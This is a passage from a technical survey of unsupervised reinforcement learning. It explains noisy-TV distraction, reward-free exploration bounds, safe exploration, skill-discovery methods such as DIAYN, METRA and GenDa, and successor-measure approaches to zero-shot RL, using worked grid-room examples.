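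*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) instead maximises the sum of log μ over all combinations of state, action and time step, where μ is the probability of each combination. Missing even one reachable combination drives the sum to minus infinity, so this objective, unlike the previous one, heavily penalises neglecting a small part of the space.

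### Noise that never becomes familiar

Suppose the room contains a screen that shows random static. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. An agent rewarded for prediction error can collect this reward forever without learning anything. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

ICM is partly protected against static, because its encoder can discard static that doesn't depend on the agent's actions and so doesn't help predict them. This protection fails if the agent has a remote control, because a change on the screen then reveals that it pressed the button. Disagreement works better in principle, since models that have seen enough static all predict 0.5 and the variance across their predictions falls to zero. How well nearest-neighbour methods handle static depends on the encoder.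 If it keeps the pixels, every frame of static is far from every other, and the screen looks like a large unexplored region.

Another remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions. The error on the static stays at 0.25, so the static earns no reward, while a learnable pixel earns a reward until the model has learned to predict it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops one such method, learning progress monitoring, but still describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem. Progress is harder to measure than error because the agent has to detect a small change between two noisy averages.

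RND's target is a fixed function with no randomness, but fresh static still gives the second network inputs it has never seen. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an RND agent with one trained to reach a goal. When the researchers added a noisy room, the RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode there. It also covered 91% of the 371 states, compared with 36% for the goal-trained agent, but the count included the different states of the noise, so its high coverage was partly a result of distraction. Noise reduced success rates only modestly, by about 11% for the RND agent (from 90%) and 8% for the goal-trained one (from 98%).

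The input to a novelty measure probably matters as much as its formula. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests RND on a 30-by-30 grid where moves are reliable but half the cells emit random pixels. It runs RND on both the pixels and the agent's coordinates to separate new images from new places. The random cells keep producing new images even after an agent that sees coordinates has run out of new cells.

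Some methods can explore fully despite noise. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent covered every state of a 256-by-256 grid with a noisy region. The noise therefore didn't trap the agent, but full coverage doesn't show how much time the agent lost in the noisy region.

### How many episodes are enough

When there are finitely many states, the agent can explore by counting how often it has tried each action in each state. The count doesn't depend on how surprising the results were, so the agent stops seeking out an unpredictable action after enough trials. Jin and colleagues proved how much experience reward-free exploration needs in this setting.

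The main difficulty is that some states are hard to reach. If the best policy for reaching a state succeeds once in a million episodes, no agent can collect much data there, and the state can hardly affect any policy's return. "Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning" (Jin et al., 2020) therefore considers the highest probability with which any policy reaches a state s, written λ(s) here. Its method ignores states where λ(s) is tiny and visits the others in proportion to λ(s).

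The algorithm handles each state and time step separately. It defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, runs an existing learning algorithm on that reward, and keeps the resulting policies. When the agent reaches the chosen state, it picks an action at random so that every action gets tried. After doing this for every state and step, the algorithm runs policies drawn at random from the whole collection and records what happens. For every state that isn't negligible, the data include each action at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could take it there. In the room, with S = 25 states, A = 5 actions and H = 20 moves per episode, this fraction is 1/5,000.

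Once the reward arrives, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and plans as if they were correct. With high probability, its policy is within a fixed multiple of ε of the best achievable return, for every possible reward at once. The number of exploration episodes is at most of order

H⁵S²A/ε²

S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps in an episode, and ε is the permitted shortfall in return, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The expression leaves out constants, logarithms and a second term, S⁴AH⁷/ε, which matters less as ε shrinks. For the room, the second term is larger than the first unless ε is below about 1/250,000, so the expression is a good guide only when the required accuracy is extremely high.

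Later work needed considerably less exploration. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) dropped the separate search for each state. Its agent keeps an upper bound on the error in its value estimates, for any policy and any reward. For each action, the bound combines the uncertainty about the immediate result, which shrinks as the action is tried more often, with the expected uncertainty at the states that may follow. The agent always takes the action with the highest bound and stops when the bound at the starting state falls to ε/2. The threshold is half of ε because planning can both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it chooses, and the two errors add up.

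Ménard and co-authors then removed another factor of H by using a bonus that shrinks faster with repeated visits. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) considers environments whose rules don't change during an episode, and caps the total reward at 1. Under that cap, its bound is S²A/ε² with only a logarithmic dependence on H. Converting the bound to Jin and colleagues' scale multiplies it by H².

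| Work | Leading term | In the room, with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² | 10 billion |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | H⁴S²A/ε² | 500 million |
| Ménard and co-authors | H³S²A/ε² | 25 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, unchanging rules | H²S²A/ε² | 1.25 million |

The last column omits constants and logarithms, so it compares rates and doesn't predict real running times. An agent that knew its moves were reliable could map the room by trying each of the five actions once in each of the 25 cells, 125 trials in total. The bounds are much larger because they also cover environments where every action has unknown, random results.

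In 2026, Ridel and Cohen proved that any algorithm needs at least order H³S²A/ε² episodes when the environment's rules may differ from step to step. This matches the upper bound of Ménard and co-authors up to logarithmic factors. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (Qiao and Wang, 2024) extended the theory to two-player games. Its bound is multiplied by the opponent's number of actions, and the players update their policies in only about H batches.

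### Why unknown rewards cost more

Learning with a single known reward takes on the order of H²SA/ε² episodes when the rules don't change within an episode. The corresponding lower bound for reward-free exploration is H²S²A/ε², which is larger by the factor of S mentioned earlier.

To see where the extra factor comes from, suppose a hatch in the floor drops the agent into a random cell, with unknown odds. If the only reward is in one corner, the agent only has to estimate the probability of landing there. But if the reward could be anything, it needs all 25 probabilities, and small errors can add up. If its estimates are 0.01 too high for 12 cells, 0.01 too low for another 12, and correct for the last, a reward of 1 in each of the first 12 cells makes it overvalue the hatch by 0.12. Jin and colleagues build their lower bound from about S states of this kind, each with actions that lead to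 about S possible destinations with nearly equal odds. The agent must therefore learn about S numbers for each of the SA state-action pairs.

Their proof relies on exponentially many possible rewards, and they left open whether a smaller set, fixed in advance, would require less exploration. Ridel and Cohen show that if the reward comes from a fixed class of moderate size, the leading term of the sample complexity falls to H³SA/ε², even though the agent doesn't see the reward while exploring. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent see all M rewards from the start, and their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³ log M/ε² episodes. All the rewards share one model of the environment. For each reward, the algorithm keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate of what its policies achieve, and it directs more exploration to rewards where the two estimates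 are far apart.

The earlier estimate that reward-free exploration of the room becomes worthwhile after about 25 tasks assumed that the agent would otherwise learn each task separately. An agent that shares its data across 25 listed tasks needs only about log 25, or 3.2, times as many episodes as for one task. On the same rough scaling, full reward-free exploration becomes competitive when log M reaches S, where M is the number of tasks and S is the number of states. For 25 states, that means about 72 billion tasks.

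A designer who can list the likely tasks should therefore probably do so, but sometimes that isn't possible. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a clinical trial whose data researchers later reanalyse for outcomes that weren't part of the original design.

### A dataset and a restart button

The exploring policies are needed only to collect the dataset that the theorem guarantees. The planner then computes a new policy from the estimated transitions and the given reward. This policy is not biased toward novelty or coverage, since any detour that lowered its return by much would violate the guarantee. If two routes to the goal are equally good and one passes through a one-way door, the theorem allows either. Methods that carry over network weights could behave differently, because some exploratory behavior may persist after fine-tuning.

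The agent has no reason to avoid irreversible moves during the exploration phase, because every episode begins again from the start. If it goes through the one-way door, it loses access to the left side of the room only until the episode ends. It has to go through many times, because the door is the only way to collect data on the ten cells behind it. Maximising long-horizon empowerment would instead lead the agent to avoid the door.

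Kaufmann and colleagues trace this assumption to a 1994 algorithm by Fiechter that required a "restart button", which later researchers regarded as a limitation. Without restarts, an agent that goes through a one-way door can't return. If it doesn't yet know which doors are one-way, no algorithm can guarantee that it will explore both sides thoroughly.

### When some states are off limits

Research on safe exploration assigns a cost to undesirable events and limits how much cost the agent may incur while exploring. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, point out that an agent with no prior information can't be guaranteed to stay within this limit, because it has to discover which actions are harmful. They therefore give the agent the cost function and one policy known to be safe, such as an existing rule-based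 driving system.

The agent begins with the safe policy and builds a model from what it sees. For every other policy, it estimates the expected cost and adds an allowance for errors in the model. Policies whose total stays under the limit become available, and the agent runs the one whose results are most uncertain. The new data shrink the allowances, so more policies become available. With high probability, no policy that the agent runs exceeds the limit. When the agent later receives a reward and a possibly different safety limit, it plans for both.

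Such an agent can still learn enough for any reward because the limit applies to the expected cost of an episode. Suppose going through the one-way door has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05. Always using the door breaks the limit, but an agent that uses it in 5% of episodes, chosen at random, stays within the limit and can learn about the far side of the door in those episodes.

The phrase "nearly no additional" in the title refers mainly to how the number of episodes grows with S, A, H and ε. The bound also contains a factor of 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost. Δ can't be larger than the limit, so a limit of 0.05 makes this factor at least 400. The theory doesn't cover a limit of zero, because that leaves no margin for trying anything new.

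A limit on the average is too weak when harm is irreversible. If nobody restarts the environment, an agent that uses the door with a probability of 5% per episode is more likely than not to be stuck behind it after 14 episodes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) applies a limit at every step, and the agent learns the costs from noisy feedback. It aims to keep the total violation small during exploration, which still permits some mistakes. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability, no violations during its main exploration stage, but policies may break the limit by a bounded amount during the estimation phase before it.

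*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that many guarantees of zero violations assume that the harm at any one step is bounded and that the safe policy satisfies the limit by a known margin. Both assumptions are reasonable for a mobile network that must keep its power use down, one of Huang and colleagues' examples, but they are harder to justify when one mistake can end the exploration.

In all of this work, the agent avoids certain states because of a cost or a limit. If the cost function leaves out the one-way door, a safe explorer will go through it to collect data, just as an unrestricted one would. A designer could set the cost to the number of cells that the agent can no longer reach, but that would amount to rewarding the agent for keeping its options open.

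## Learning a set of distinguishable skills

Covering every state is impractical when the state includes every joint angle of a walking robot. In skill learning, the agent instead uses the time before it knows the task to learn a limited number of behaviours, each selected by an input z to the policy. It can then solve a later task by choosing among or combining these behaviours.

Suppose an agent in the 25-cell room has four skills, one for walking to each corner. If the goal is later placed in an unknown corner, the agent finds it within four episodes by trying each skill once. For longer tasks, a second policy can pick a new skill every four moves. In a 20-move episode it makes five choices, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, compared with about 95 trillion for an agent that picks one of five actions at every move.

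The shorter list helps only if it contains something useful. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues for a repertoire large and varied enough to likely include useful skills. But Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine later proved that skills learned by maximising mutual information don't include an optimal policy for every reward.

### Inferring the skill from the state

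Most methods start from the mutual information between the state S and the skill Z, which has two equivalent forms:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = H(S) − H(S | Z)

The first form is large when an observer can infer the skill from the state. The second is large when the skills together reach many states but the states each skill reaches are predictable.

If the four corner skills are chosen with equal probability and only the final cell is observed, the uncertainty about the skill is log 4 = 1.39 nats, which equals 2 bits. Papers on skills usually use nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. Seeing the final corner removes all of this uncertainty. In the second form, the entropy of the final cell, H(S), is also 1.39 nats, and H(S | Z) is zero because the skill determines the cell. If each skill instead ended in one of six cells of its own, chosen uniformly at random, H(S) would rise to log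 24 = 3.18 nats and H(S | Z) to log 6 = 1.79 nats, but the difference would still be 1.39 nats.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, used both forms to extend empowerment from action sequences to skills. Their method, VIC, runs a skill until it terminates. A second network, q, then predicts the skill from the first and last states, and the agent's reward is higher when q assigns a higher probability to the correct skill. In a grid where a random push followed 20% of moves, the agent learned 30 skills that ended in different places.

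Skills have an advantage over fixed action sequences because they can react to what happens. Gregor and colleagues built a grid patterned like a chessboard, where only left and right moves are safe on some cells and only up and down moves are safe on the others. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap that it rarely escapes. Moves also sometimes fail, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Empowerment measured over fixed sequences is low, and it falls further as the sequences get longer. VIC learned skills that respond to the current cell and reach different parts of the board.

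Gregor and colleagues also suggest that an agent could seek out states where many skills are available, but this objective is separate from learning the skills.

### DIAYN step by step

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, turned the first form of the objective into a widely used algorithm, DIAYN. It repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a skill z at random, with all skills equally likely, and keeps it for the whole episode.
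2. The policy receives the current state and z, and chooses an action.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the state and estimates the probability q(z | s) of each skill. The agent's reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill.
4. The policy trains on this reward, while the discriminator trains to identify the skill correctly.

With four skills, p(z) is 1/4. If the discriminator assigns each skill the same probability, q is also 1/4 and the reward is zero. The reward is 0.69 when the discriminator assigns the correct skill a probability of 50%, 1.38 at 99%, and −0.92 at 10%. The policy and the discriminator both do better when the skills are easy to tell apart, so their objectives don't conflict, which avoids some of the instability of adversarial training.

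The term −log p(z) is constant when all skills are equally likely, but removing it would change the agent's behaviour. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so without the constant the agent would receive a negative reward at every step and would end the episode as soon as possible if it could.

DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues include this term because even a slight difference between states is enough to make skills distinguishable. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will sometimes stray into them and lose reward, so the two skills move apart. For two skills on a grid with an even number of rows, they show that one solution is for each skill to visit its own half of the grid evenly, which reaches the maximum information of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The randomness term favours a short border between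 the halves, such as one across a narrow passage.

### Using the skills

In simulation, DIAYN learned recognisable movements without any task reward. Half cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. Hopper, which has one leg, learned to balance, hop and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along curves, but not in a straight line.

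Eysenbach and colleagues then tested three uses for the skills. For fine-tuning, they scored the skills on a task and continued training the best one on the task's reward. On all three robots, this was faster than training from random weights, but the learning curves leave out the pretraining steps.

The second use was hierarchical control, in which a new policy, the meta-controller, chooses skills instead of actions. The cheetah had to clear hurdles, and the meta-controller chose a skill every 10 steps. The ant had to visit five waypoints in order, and the meta-controller chose a skill every 100 steps and received a reward only at each waypoint. It did better on both tasks than two standard algorithms and a method with an exploration bonus. In a simpler navigation task with 25 goals spread evenly over the space, reward increased with the number of skills.

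On the ant task, results improved further when the discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass. Skills then had to differ in where the ant went, not in its pose. Like the choice of sensors for empowerment, this restriction relies on the designer knowing that later tasks will be about location.

The third use was imitation, in which the discriminator identified the skill most likely to have produced the states in a demonstration. DIAYN reproduced three of four cheetah demonstrations but failed on the fourth, a handstand, presumably because it had not learned a similar skill.

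DIAYN fixes the probability of sampling each skill, whereas VIC can learn it. In the cheetah test, VIC soon sampled only a handful of skills. It sampled skills that were already distinct more often, so they received more training and the others had little chance to improve.

### Changing what the reward measures

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, started from the second form of the objective. Their method, DADS, trains a network to predict the next state s′ from the current state and the skill. The reward compares that prediction with the average over L randomly drawn skills:

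r = log q(s′ | s, z) − log[(1/L) Σᵢ q(s′ | s, zᵢ)]

Suppose four skills each move the agent from the centre in a different direction. The cell on the right has a probability of 1 under the skill for moving right and 0 under the others, so its average probability is 1/4 over a sample containing each skill once. The reward for moving right is log(1 ÷ 1/4) = log 4, or about 1.39. A skill earns a high reward if its results are easy to predict and differ from those of other skills.

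After pretraining, the agent can also use the predictor to plan. Given a reward, it simulates many sequences of skills, each held for several steps, and scores them. It runs the first skill of the best plan, observes where it ends up and plans again, with no further training. Sharma and colleagues plan over skills because predicting the effects of one gait is easier than predicting the effects of every possible leg movement. They report that this clearly outperformed ordinary model-based learning and a policy trained to reach given goals. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* presents a later version that reuses old data so that the method can run on a real four-legged robot.

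Two other methods explicitly encourage coverage. *APS* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) estimates H(S) as APT does. For H(S | Z), it uses successor features, which predict the features of future states. The input z weights those features, and the agent can estimate the weights for a new task by linear regression on the task's rewards.

*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) matches skills with transitions between states instead of single states. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give high scores to skill-transition pairs that occurred together and low scores to mismatched pairs. The reward is the entropy of the network's learned descriptions of transitions. On URLB, CIC adapted to later tasks 1.79 times as well as earlier skill methods. Much of that gain may come from the entropy reward, which also encourages the agent to spread out.

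### The ceiling at log 4

With four equally likely skills, I(S; Z) can't exceed log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, because H(Z) is log 4 and the uncertainty about Z that remains after observing S can't be negative. The skills reach this maximum once an observer can reliably tell them apart from the states they visit, even if the agent barely moves.

In the room, three very different sets of skills have the same score. The last column assumes that the goal is equally likely to be in any of the 25 cells.

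| Where the four skills end | Information | Average distance from the goal to the nearest end point |
|---|---|---|
| Cells beside the centre | 1.39 nats | 1.48 moves |
| Cells diagonal to the centre | 1.39 nats | 1.20 moves |
| Corners | 1.39 nats | 1.60 moves |

The diagonal cells are the best preparation for these goals, but the objective doesn't favor them. Moving as far as possible leads to the corners, which are the worst preparation. The differences hardly matter in a room this small.

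A robot on open ground can earn nearly all of the reward for distinguishable skills without learning to walk. If an ant robot holds one leg at four different angles and the discriminator identifies the angle with 99% confidence, the reward is already 1.38 nats out of a possible 1.39. Learning to walk in four directions is much harder and could add only 0.01 nats. Training a hundred skills would raise the maximum to 4.61 nats, but the robot could also reach that by holding a hundred distinguishable poses.

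Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained DIAYN and DADS on the ant with continuous skills, where z is a vector instead of one item from a list. With both methods, the ant learned to pose on the spot unless the designers restricted what counted as a difference between skills. This seems to conflict with the original DIAYN paper, in which ants walked, but that paper used a discrete list of skills, so the later experiment was not a direct repeat. Both results are consistent with an objective that permits walking but does not require it.

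Park and colleagues found that APS, which adds coverage, also failed to produce large, consistent movements. A robot has so many possible postures that an agent can keep finding new ones while staying in one place.

### Rewarding distance

Park and colleagues' method, LSD, grew out of a closer look at VIC. A network φ maps each state to a point in a learned space, and the skill z is a vector in the same space. If Δ is the agent's movement in that space from the start of the episode to the end, a common version of VIC's objective is, up to a constant,

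Δ · z − ½‖Δ‖²

The first term rewards movement in the direction of z, and the second penalises long movements. For z = (1, 0), a movement of (1, 0) scores 0.5 and a movement of (3, 0) scores −1.5. The score is highest when the movement equals z, so moving further lowers it.

LSD keeps the first term and drops the second. On its own, this would let φ inflate the distances while the agent stood still. LSD therefore requires that two states lie no further apart in the learned space than they do in the original one (a Lipschitz constraint). The agent can then increase its reward only by changing its actual state. The total also divides neatly into a reward for each step:

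r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

With this reward, the simulated ant learned to travel far in almost every direction, even without hints about which coordinates mattered. To reach a goal g, the agent sets z to point from φ(s) towards φ(g) and updates z as it moves. This requires no further training, and in some tests it did better than training a meta-controller.

LSD's weakness is its measure of distance. Two camera images can differ in thousands of pixels because a shadow moved, while a robot's change of position may alter only a few. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replace the distance between states with the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. They require

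‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

for all adjacent states, meaning states one step apart. Two states can then be ten units apart in the learned space only if the agent needs at least ten steps to travel between them.

In the room, φ could be the cell's coordinates, since adjacent cells are one unit apart. For the diagonal skill z = (0.71, 0.71), each move up or to the right earns a reward of 0.71. An agent that takes one such step and stops gets 0.71 in total, while one that walks to the corner gets 2.83. DIAYN would give both final cells the same reward if the discriminator recognised the skill equally well from each.

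Formally, METRA replaces mutual information with a Wasserstein dependency measure. Mutual information depends on how distinguishable the skills' states are, whereas the Wasserstein measure also depends on how far apart they are. Training alternates between the map, which learns to align recorded movements with their skills within the one-unit limit, and the policy, which learns to move along z.

METRA aims to cover the kinds of variation that take longest to traverse, rather than every state. A two-dimensional map can represent only two of these, which for an ant are its x and y positions on the ground. The map mostly leaves out leg poses because the ant can change them in a few steps. This is rather like principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data by its directions of greatest variation, but with travel time in place of ordinary distance.

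### METRA's results

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. The ant and the half cheetah received measurements of their own state, while a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. METRA was the only method to learn varied locomotion from images for the four-legged robot and the humanoid. Coloured floors helped by letting the agents work out where they were.

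METRA had the widest coverage in most of the environments. Methods that only seek novelty failed to explore the ground fully even with the ant, whose state has 29 numbers, because they could always find new combinations of joint angles. Park and colleagues counted every place these methods visited during training, so changing their behaviour over time did not put them at a disadvantage. When comparing METRA with other skill methods, they counted only the places its current skills reached. When a meta-controller chose among fixed skills, METRA was best or nearly best on five tasks. It was also best on all five tests of reaching a given goal.

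The locomotion tests favour a method built to cover distance, since they measure how much ground the agent visits or whether it can reach a distant goal. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) had reported that its skills went further than DIAYN's, but acknowledged that distance travelled was a measure well suited to its method, which aimed for the furthest goals it could reach. The kitchen is a useful exception because it counts the tasks the arm completes, such as opening a cupboard or moving a kettle.

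METRA also has a limitation with one-way doors, because distance in its learned space is the same in both directions. Each step can cover at most one unit, so the two sides of the door are at most one unit apart. Park and colleagues note that the learned distance never exceeds the shorter of the two travel times, and suggest using an asymmetric distance instead. METRA's current reward gives an agent no reason to avoid the door, and a skill that points in that direction will take the agent through it.

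### How much is still mutual information?

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute the explanation for METRA's success. They argue, based on what the program actually computes, that mutual information accounts for most of that success.

METRA's theory limits the distance between every pair of adjacent states, but its code applies a single penalty to all of them, so the limit holds only on average. After long training on the ant, Zheng and colleagues measured 10,000 transitions and found an average squared distance of 0.9884, with individual values spread around it. They also showed that METRA's objective for the map is approximately a contrastive lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. Replacing that objective with the contrastive bound gave the same performance.

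The policy's reward is a different matter. For a movement Δ in the learned space, the full bound is

Δ · z − log E[exp(Δ · z′)]

where the average E is over randomly drawn skills z′. METRA uses only the first term. The effect is easy to see with four skills that point right, left, up and down, when the agent moves along its own skill's direction.

| Distance moved along z | First term only | Full bound |
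|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.39 |

The full bound levels off at log 4, the same ceiling as before. Zheng and colleagues call the second term anti-exploration, and it has much the same effect as the penalty that LSD dropped. When they put this term back into the reward, their method failed to discover skills.

That method, contrastive successor features (CSF), learns the map with the contrastive bound and trains the policy on the first term alone. It predicts the total future movement in the learned space and multiplies the result by z, rather than predicting a single number for future reward. Across six environments it performed about as well as METRA, with each method ahead on some tasks. However, replacing its way of scoring a transition against a skill with any of three alternatives ruined performance.

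Zheng and colleagues describe the reduced reward as an information bottleneck, which is one mutual information minus another. They argue convincingly that METRA's map doesn't need Wasserstein distance. But maximising I(S; Z) alone still failed in their experiment, so the earlier criticism of DIAYN's objective still holds. Their account and METRA's give the policy the same reward and differ mainly in how they derive it.

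### When a skill changes its meaning

METRA and CSF store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Because the map φ keeps changing during training, a label z stored with an old episode may no longer describe what the agent did. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem semantic drift. (Jongchan Park leads this group, while Seohong Park led the work on LSD and METRA.)

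Suppose an early map assigns walking right to the direction (1, 0), and the agent stores such a walk with the label z = (1, 0). The map later rotates, and the same walk now points along (0, 1). Under the old label its reward is zero, although the agent did just what the skill required at the time. The new method, GenDa, relabels the episode with the direction that the current map gives it:

z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) / ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖

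Here s₀ and s_T are the first and last states. The label becomes (0, 1), and each step of the walk again earns a reward of 1. GenDa trains the policy on a mix of these labels, the original ones, and labels computed from shorter stretches of the episode.

If relabelling always makes the labels follow the map, the map could send every episode in the same direction and still match the labels perfectly. GenDa prevents this with a term that pushes the directions of different episodes apart.

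Without relabelling, extra training on stored data can do harm, because the agent learns more from outdated labels. According to the 2026 study, one update per eight environment steps is a common rate. At a higher rate on the humanoid, the earlier methods became unstable, while GenDa made use of the additional updates. After 2 million steps of pretraining, GenDa reached a success rate of 0.73 on the humanoid's standard goal task, compared with 0.83 after 10 million.

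### Skills tied to a place

Park and colleagues found a second problem when they changed the humanoid's starting point, which had been fixed during pretraining. With the same z, METRA's policy followed a different path from the new starting point. The policy took the humanoid's absolute position as input and had come to depend on it. An agent far to the right was probably following a skill for going right almost every time it was there, so it had little practice going left from that position.

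GenDa therefore changes the policy's input, using an encoder to pass on the information that the map φ leaves out. Since φ mostly records the agent's location, the policy mainly receives the agent's posture. The table shows success rates on later tasks after training a meta-controller for 20,000 steps on top of fixed skills.

| Robot and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
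| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

These are averages over only four runs, but the drop for the older methods is too large to put down to chance. METRA's success on the humanoid fell from 0.52 to 0.04, even though the robot and the laws of motion stayed the same. METRA was slightly ahead on the quadruped at its usual start, so GenDa's advantage with that robot comes almost entirely from coping with unfamiliar positions. The gains were smaller with camera images, where GenDa's success on the humanoid from random starts was 0.30, compared with 0.18 for CSF.

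A version of GenDa without the encoder still covered a wide area in pretraining but did poorly from random starts. Coverage during pretraining can therefore overstate how reusable the skills are, because it measures how many places the agent can reach from its usual start, not whether it can walk in any direction from anywhere.

The encoder also helped with new backgrounds. When the experimenters replaced the quadruped's floor with plain colours, GenDa kept 81% of its coverage, compared with 41% without the encoder. With gradient patterns, the figures fell to 62% and 23%. Park and colleagues concede that rewarding distance favours large movements and makes it harder to learn the small, precise ones needed for handling objects.

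### Skills from recordings

All of these methods discover behaviours through trial and error. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts them from recordings of already competent agents. Its method, HiSD, divides each recording into stretches, such as gathering wood or making a tool, and gives similar stretches the same label. It then finds recurring sequences of labels and treats each one as a larger skill made of smaller ones. It needs no rewards or records of the actions taken, but the designers must set the maximum number of skills.

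Harvey and colleagues tested the method on the video game Minecraft and on Craftax, a simpler two-dimensional game inspired by it. The method found more coherent hierarchies than two others that had additional information about the tasks. They also report faster and more stable learning on later tasks, as a proof of concept.

An approach like this avoids the log 4 problem because it doesn't reward the agent for being distinguishable. But it is somewhat less general, because the skills reflect tasks that somebody had already chosen. The Craftax recordings came from a planner pursuing set goals, and the Minecraft recordings came from a pretrained agent collecting stone.

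## Learning to solve any reward as soon as it is given

A set of skills may not include the behaviour that a new reward requires. An agent could instead learn to predict how often it will visit each state after a given move, which would let it work out how good that move is for any reward. Most methods for zero-shot RL, which allows no planning or further training once the reward arrives, build on this idea.

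Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, note that zero-shot RL is easy with unlimited computing resources. An agent could list all possible rewards, up to some precision, and learn the best policy for each in advance. The list would be far too long, so practical methods rely on what tasks have in common. For example, an agent that has learned to get from a to b and from b to c has already learned a good deal about getting from a to c.

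### One table, two rewards

For example, an agent in a corridor of three cells can step left, step right or wait. Its policy is to go right and then stay in the right-hand cell. It starts in the middle cell and can choose any first move before returning to that policy. The table shows its expected discounted visits to each cell with γ = 0.9, counting from the cell it occupies after the first move.

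| First move from the middle | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the first row, the agent visits the left cell once, passes through the middle one move later (0.9) and then stays on the right (0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 8.1). These numbers are the successor measure M of the policy. To find the value of a move, the agent multiplies each entry in its row by the reward in that cell and adds up the results:

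Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over the states s′

If the right cell gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, the reward vector is (0, 0, 1) and the three moves have values of 8.1, 9 and 10, so the agent should go right. If only the left cell gives a reward, the vector is (1, 0, 0), the same table gives values of 1, 0 and 0, and the agent should go left. The agent needs no new experience to switch from one reward to the other.

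However, the value of 1 for the second reward is much too low, since an agent that went left and stayed there would earn 10. The value is low because the table is computed for an agent that goes back to heading right after its first move. From the right-hand cell, the table would not help at all with this reward, because such an agent never gets back to the left cell, whatever its first move. A zero-shot agent therefore needs predictions for many policies, including a good one for each reward.

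### Successor features

A robot with a camera has too many states to list in a table. Successor features describe each state by a short list of numbers φ(s), called features, and predict the discounted sum of future features, ψ(s, a). If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s)·w, then the value of action a in state s is ψ(s, a)·w.

A single network covers many policies by taking the weights z as an extra input. The policy for z picks the action with the largest ψ(s, a, z)·z. When a reward arrives, the agent finds z by linear regression, as in APS. If the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features and the predictions are correct, the resulting policy is optimal.

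How well this works depends on the features. Suppose the only feature in the corridor is position, with values −1, 0 and 1. For a reward in the middle cell, the best-fitting weight is zero, so the agent behaves as though it had no task. Touati and colleagues found a similar problem in a maze where the state was already a pair of coordinates. Several methods for learning features left the coordinates largely unchanged, and agents using those features couldn't learn to reach given goals.

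A few features can be enough if they are well chosen. On a circle of n cells, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle are enough to reach any of the n goals. A weighted sum of the two can form a smooth function that peaks at the goal, so an agent that moves toward higher values arrives there, even though the sum can't reproduce a reward given in only one cell.

### Forward-backward representations

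Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need to choose features beforehand. Their method splits the successor measure into two learned parts:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

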